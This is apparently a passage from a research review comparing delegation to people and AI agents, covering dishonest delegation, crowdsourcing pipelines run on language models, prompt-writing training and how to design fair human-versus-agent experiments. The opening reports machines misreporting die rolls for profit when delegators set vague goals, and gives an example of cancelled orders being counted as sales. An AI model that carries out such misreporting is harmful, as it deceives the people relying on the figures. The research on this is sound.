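To cheat by writing rules, a person has to write something like "if the die shows 1, report 6." With the dial, they can get the same result without writing an instruction to misreport, and Köbis and colleagues think this makes cheating more comfortable.

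The 15% honesty rate probably exaggerates how many people meant to cheat. Only one of the seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned the dial at random would have looked honest 14% of the time. But random choice can't explain the whole result. Between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial set it to maximum profit, and the main findings held when the researchers compared the totals reported instead of sorting people into categories.

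No one in these experiments set a dial for a human worker, so they can't show whether vague goals lead to more cheating with machines than with people. They do show that a delegator may have a reason to leave something out of the instructions. For example, a sales manager who writes "make October look as strong as possible" can get cancelled orders counted as sales without asking for it. Templates and clarifying questions help delegators who forgot to say something, but they may not help when a manager like this one prefers to leave it unsaid.

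### Procedures and habits borrowed from people

Before agents were common, researchers gave language models procedures designed for crowd workers. These procedures, called crowdsourcing pipelines, divide a large job into small steps for different people. In Find-Fix-Verify, for example, some workers find passages that need shortening, others rewrite them, and a third group checks the rewrites.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?*, had 20 students rebuild seven such pipelines using text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. Every pipeline worked at least once. Of the 19 attempts in the published table, classmates judged 16 to be correct copies, and in 10 the students thought the pipeline did better than a single prompt for the whole job. Each student needed only three test cases and chose how to score them. The students compared one use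 of the model with another, and no crowd workers did the same tasks for comparison.

The students observed that people could balance competing demands in an instruction without being told how, while the model needed an explicit priority. They also observed that the model responded well to abstract requests such as "more diverse titles", whereas crowd workers tend to stay close to the examples they have seen. The crowd workers' interface also restricted what they could submit, while the model had only text.

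The students' beliefs about the model affected the instructions they wrote. One student kept Find-Fix-Verify's voting step, which exists because people make mistakes. Another replaced it with a grammar check, believing that models don't vary as people do. Wu and colleagues say this belief is arguably inaccurate, since the same prompt can produce different answers.

Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, watched people with no AI expertise try to design a chatbot by writing prompts. The participants expected the chatbot to take instructions as a person would. They often preferred to tell it what to do when an example might have worked better, and they drew general conclusions from a single success or failure.

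These habits make sense with a colleague. A person who follows an instruction once will probably follow it again, and will understand two polite versions of the same sentence the same way. But the GPT-3 models in use at the time could respond very differently to a change in wording that no person would think important.

Models have improved much since then. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) cites several studies in which models matched or beat crowd workers on language tasks. The lessons about particular wordings are therefore largely out of date. The lesson about leaving out information still seems to apply, judging by how often agents running on GPT-5.6 and similar models failed in AM-Bench when nobody told them the goal.

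### Training people to write requirements

If missing information is the lasting problem, people might need practice in supplying it more than tips on phrasing. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether beginning programmers write prompts that fail because they lack the technical vocabulary or because they don't realize how much information the model needs. The information mattered more than the vocabulary.

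Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, tested a way to teach it. They randomly assigned 30 novices to two kinds of training, each lasting 40 minutes. One group watched a video on good prompting and practiced with ChatGPT. The other practiced writing requirements, such as the size of the board in a game of Tetris, and got three kinds of feedback:

- A chatbot hinted at what was missing or wrong. If the learner forgot the title, it might ask what was at the top of the board.
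- When the learner got a requirement right, the system showed an expert's wording of it.
- When a requirement was wrong or ambiguous, the system could show a game that took it the wrong way. "Use keys to move pieces" might produce a Tetris game in which pieces move upward.

Before and after the training, all participants wrote prompts meant to reproduce existing programs, such as a customized game of tic-tac-toe and a travel adviser. The score averaged the share of necessary requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the share of desired features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt.

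The group that practiced requirements improved by about 19 points, from 21.9% to 40.9%. The other group started at 24.8% and gained less than 1 point. Some of the first group's gain was in the skill the training had just drilled, but the quality of GPT-4o's output also rose, by 12.7 points. The trained group left out fewer requirements (3.2 per person instead of 5.6) but made slightly more mistakes in the ones they wrote.

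Part of the improvement may have come from effort. On the final test, the trained group worked for 19 minutes and wrote much longer prompts than the other group, which worked for 14. Even after training, no one scored above 63%.

Across all the prompts, better requirements were associated with better output (a rank correlation of 0.71). Omissions did more damage than mistakes, which a model can sometimes correct. The number of missing requirements had a correlation of −0.49 with output quality, while the number of incorrect ones had almost none.

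Software that rewrites prompts automatically didn't substitute for the training. The group that had watched the video gained 7.3 points with the software's help. The software could add common requirements, such as a message when a game ends in a tie, but it never added unusual ones, such as crossing out the winning squares, unless the person had asked for them.

Ma, Shen and colleagues then ran the same prompts through o3-mini, a newer reasoning model. Output quality rose by about 10 points, and its correlation with the quality of the requirements rose to 0.80. The trained group's gain grew from 19 points to 23. The correlation rose most for the game Connect4, from 0.10 to 0.67, partly because o3-mini was better at building the customized features people requested. A better model made a good specification more valuable in this comparison, but it covers only one pair of models, and both are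 now old.

The test was easier than real delegation in one respect, because the novices could inspect the finished program and describe what they saw. A sales manager who delegates a report has to decide what it should contain before it exists, and an hour of practice at describing Tetris may not help much with that decision.

### What a valid side-by-side test requires

For the tic-tac-toe task, Ma, Shen and colleagues told the novices to write for "ChatGPT (or a student in an intro to CS class)", but gave the prompts only to models. Giving the prompts to students as well would have shown whether the same omissions cause the same failures in people.

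To test a practice, an experiment has to try two versions of the brief on both people and agents. The versions must differ only in that practice. For example, one might include last month's report and the other leave it out. An agent can attempt both versions, but people remember their first attempt, so each person needs to be randomly assigned to one version. Suppose the results are as follows.

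| Worker | Success without the example | Success with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Agents | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

The example seems to help juniors twice as much as agents, although the gains are closer as a share of failures (a third for juniors and a quarter for agents). A bigger problem is that the 10-point difference between the gains could easily be luck, even if the agents' figures were exact, because with 100 juniors for each version the margin of error on their gain is about 14 points. Running more agents is cheap, but the test also needs several hundred people.

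Differences in ability can also distort the comparison. *Hiding Behind Machines*, a 2021 experiment on blame, let people delegate a logic task either to another participant or to an algorithm programmed to make errors as often as participants did, so neither option was the better worker. Researchers can't match a capable agent to a junior employee that precisely. They can instead give some people and some agents the full specification, which shows how often each group fails for reasons other than a poor specification.

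The people also need normal working conditions. Early studies in which GPT-4 beat crowd workers at labeling text drew criticism for departing from standard crowdsourcing practice and for judging individual workers instead of the whole process. To address this, *If in a crowdsourced data annotation pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) used 415 workers and combined their labels, as a careful employer would. An office experiment would let juniors ask the manager questions if the agents can, and would give both the same files.

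Experimenters also have to make sure that the people do the work themselves. If half the juniors paste the brief into a chatbot, the experiment partly compares AI with AI. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a study of crowd workers paid to summarize medical abstracts, concluded that AI was already writing much of the text.

Finally, the test should keep the bad briefs in its data. In the tax experiment, Köbis and colleagues screened out likely bots, then removed 257 of the remaining writers (27%) because their instructions made no sense. Most had misunderstood the task and asked the worker to apply the tax or change its rate. Removing them was reasonable in a study of honesty, but a study of specification failures would need to record what a junior and an agent each do with such instructions.
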